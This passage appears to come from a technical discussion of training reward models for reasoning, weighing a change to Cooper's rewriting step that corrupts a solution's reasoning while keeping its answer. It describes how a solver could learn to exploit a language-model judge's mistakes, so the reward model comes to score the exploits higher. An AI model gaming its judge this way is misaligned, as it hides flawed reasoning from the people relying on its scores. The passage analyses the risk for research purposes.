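A developer could change Cooper's rewriting step to make the language model corrupt the reasoning and keep the answer. The reward model would then receive new answer-matched pairs in the solver's current style throughout training. But the rule-based checker could no longer confirm the labels, because it would accept both solutions. It also couldn't guarantee that the uncorrupted solution is sound, since the solver sometimes reaches the right answer through flawed reasoning.

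Something else would have to judge the reasoning at every update. Chi and Wang's prover can do this for formal logic, and comparing the reasoning with a worked solution can do it for some calculations. For ordinary prose, the judge would most likely be another language model, and the solver could then learn to exploit that model's mistakes. If the judge labels an exploit as sound, the update trains the reward model to score it even higher.
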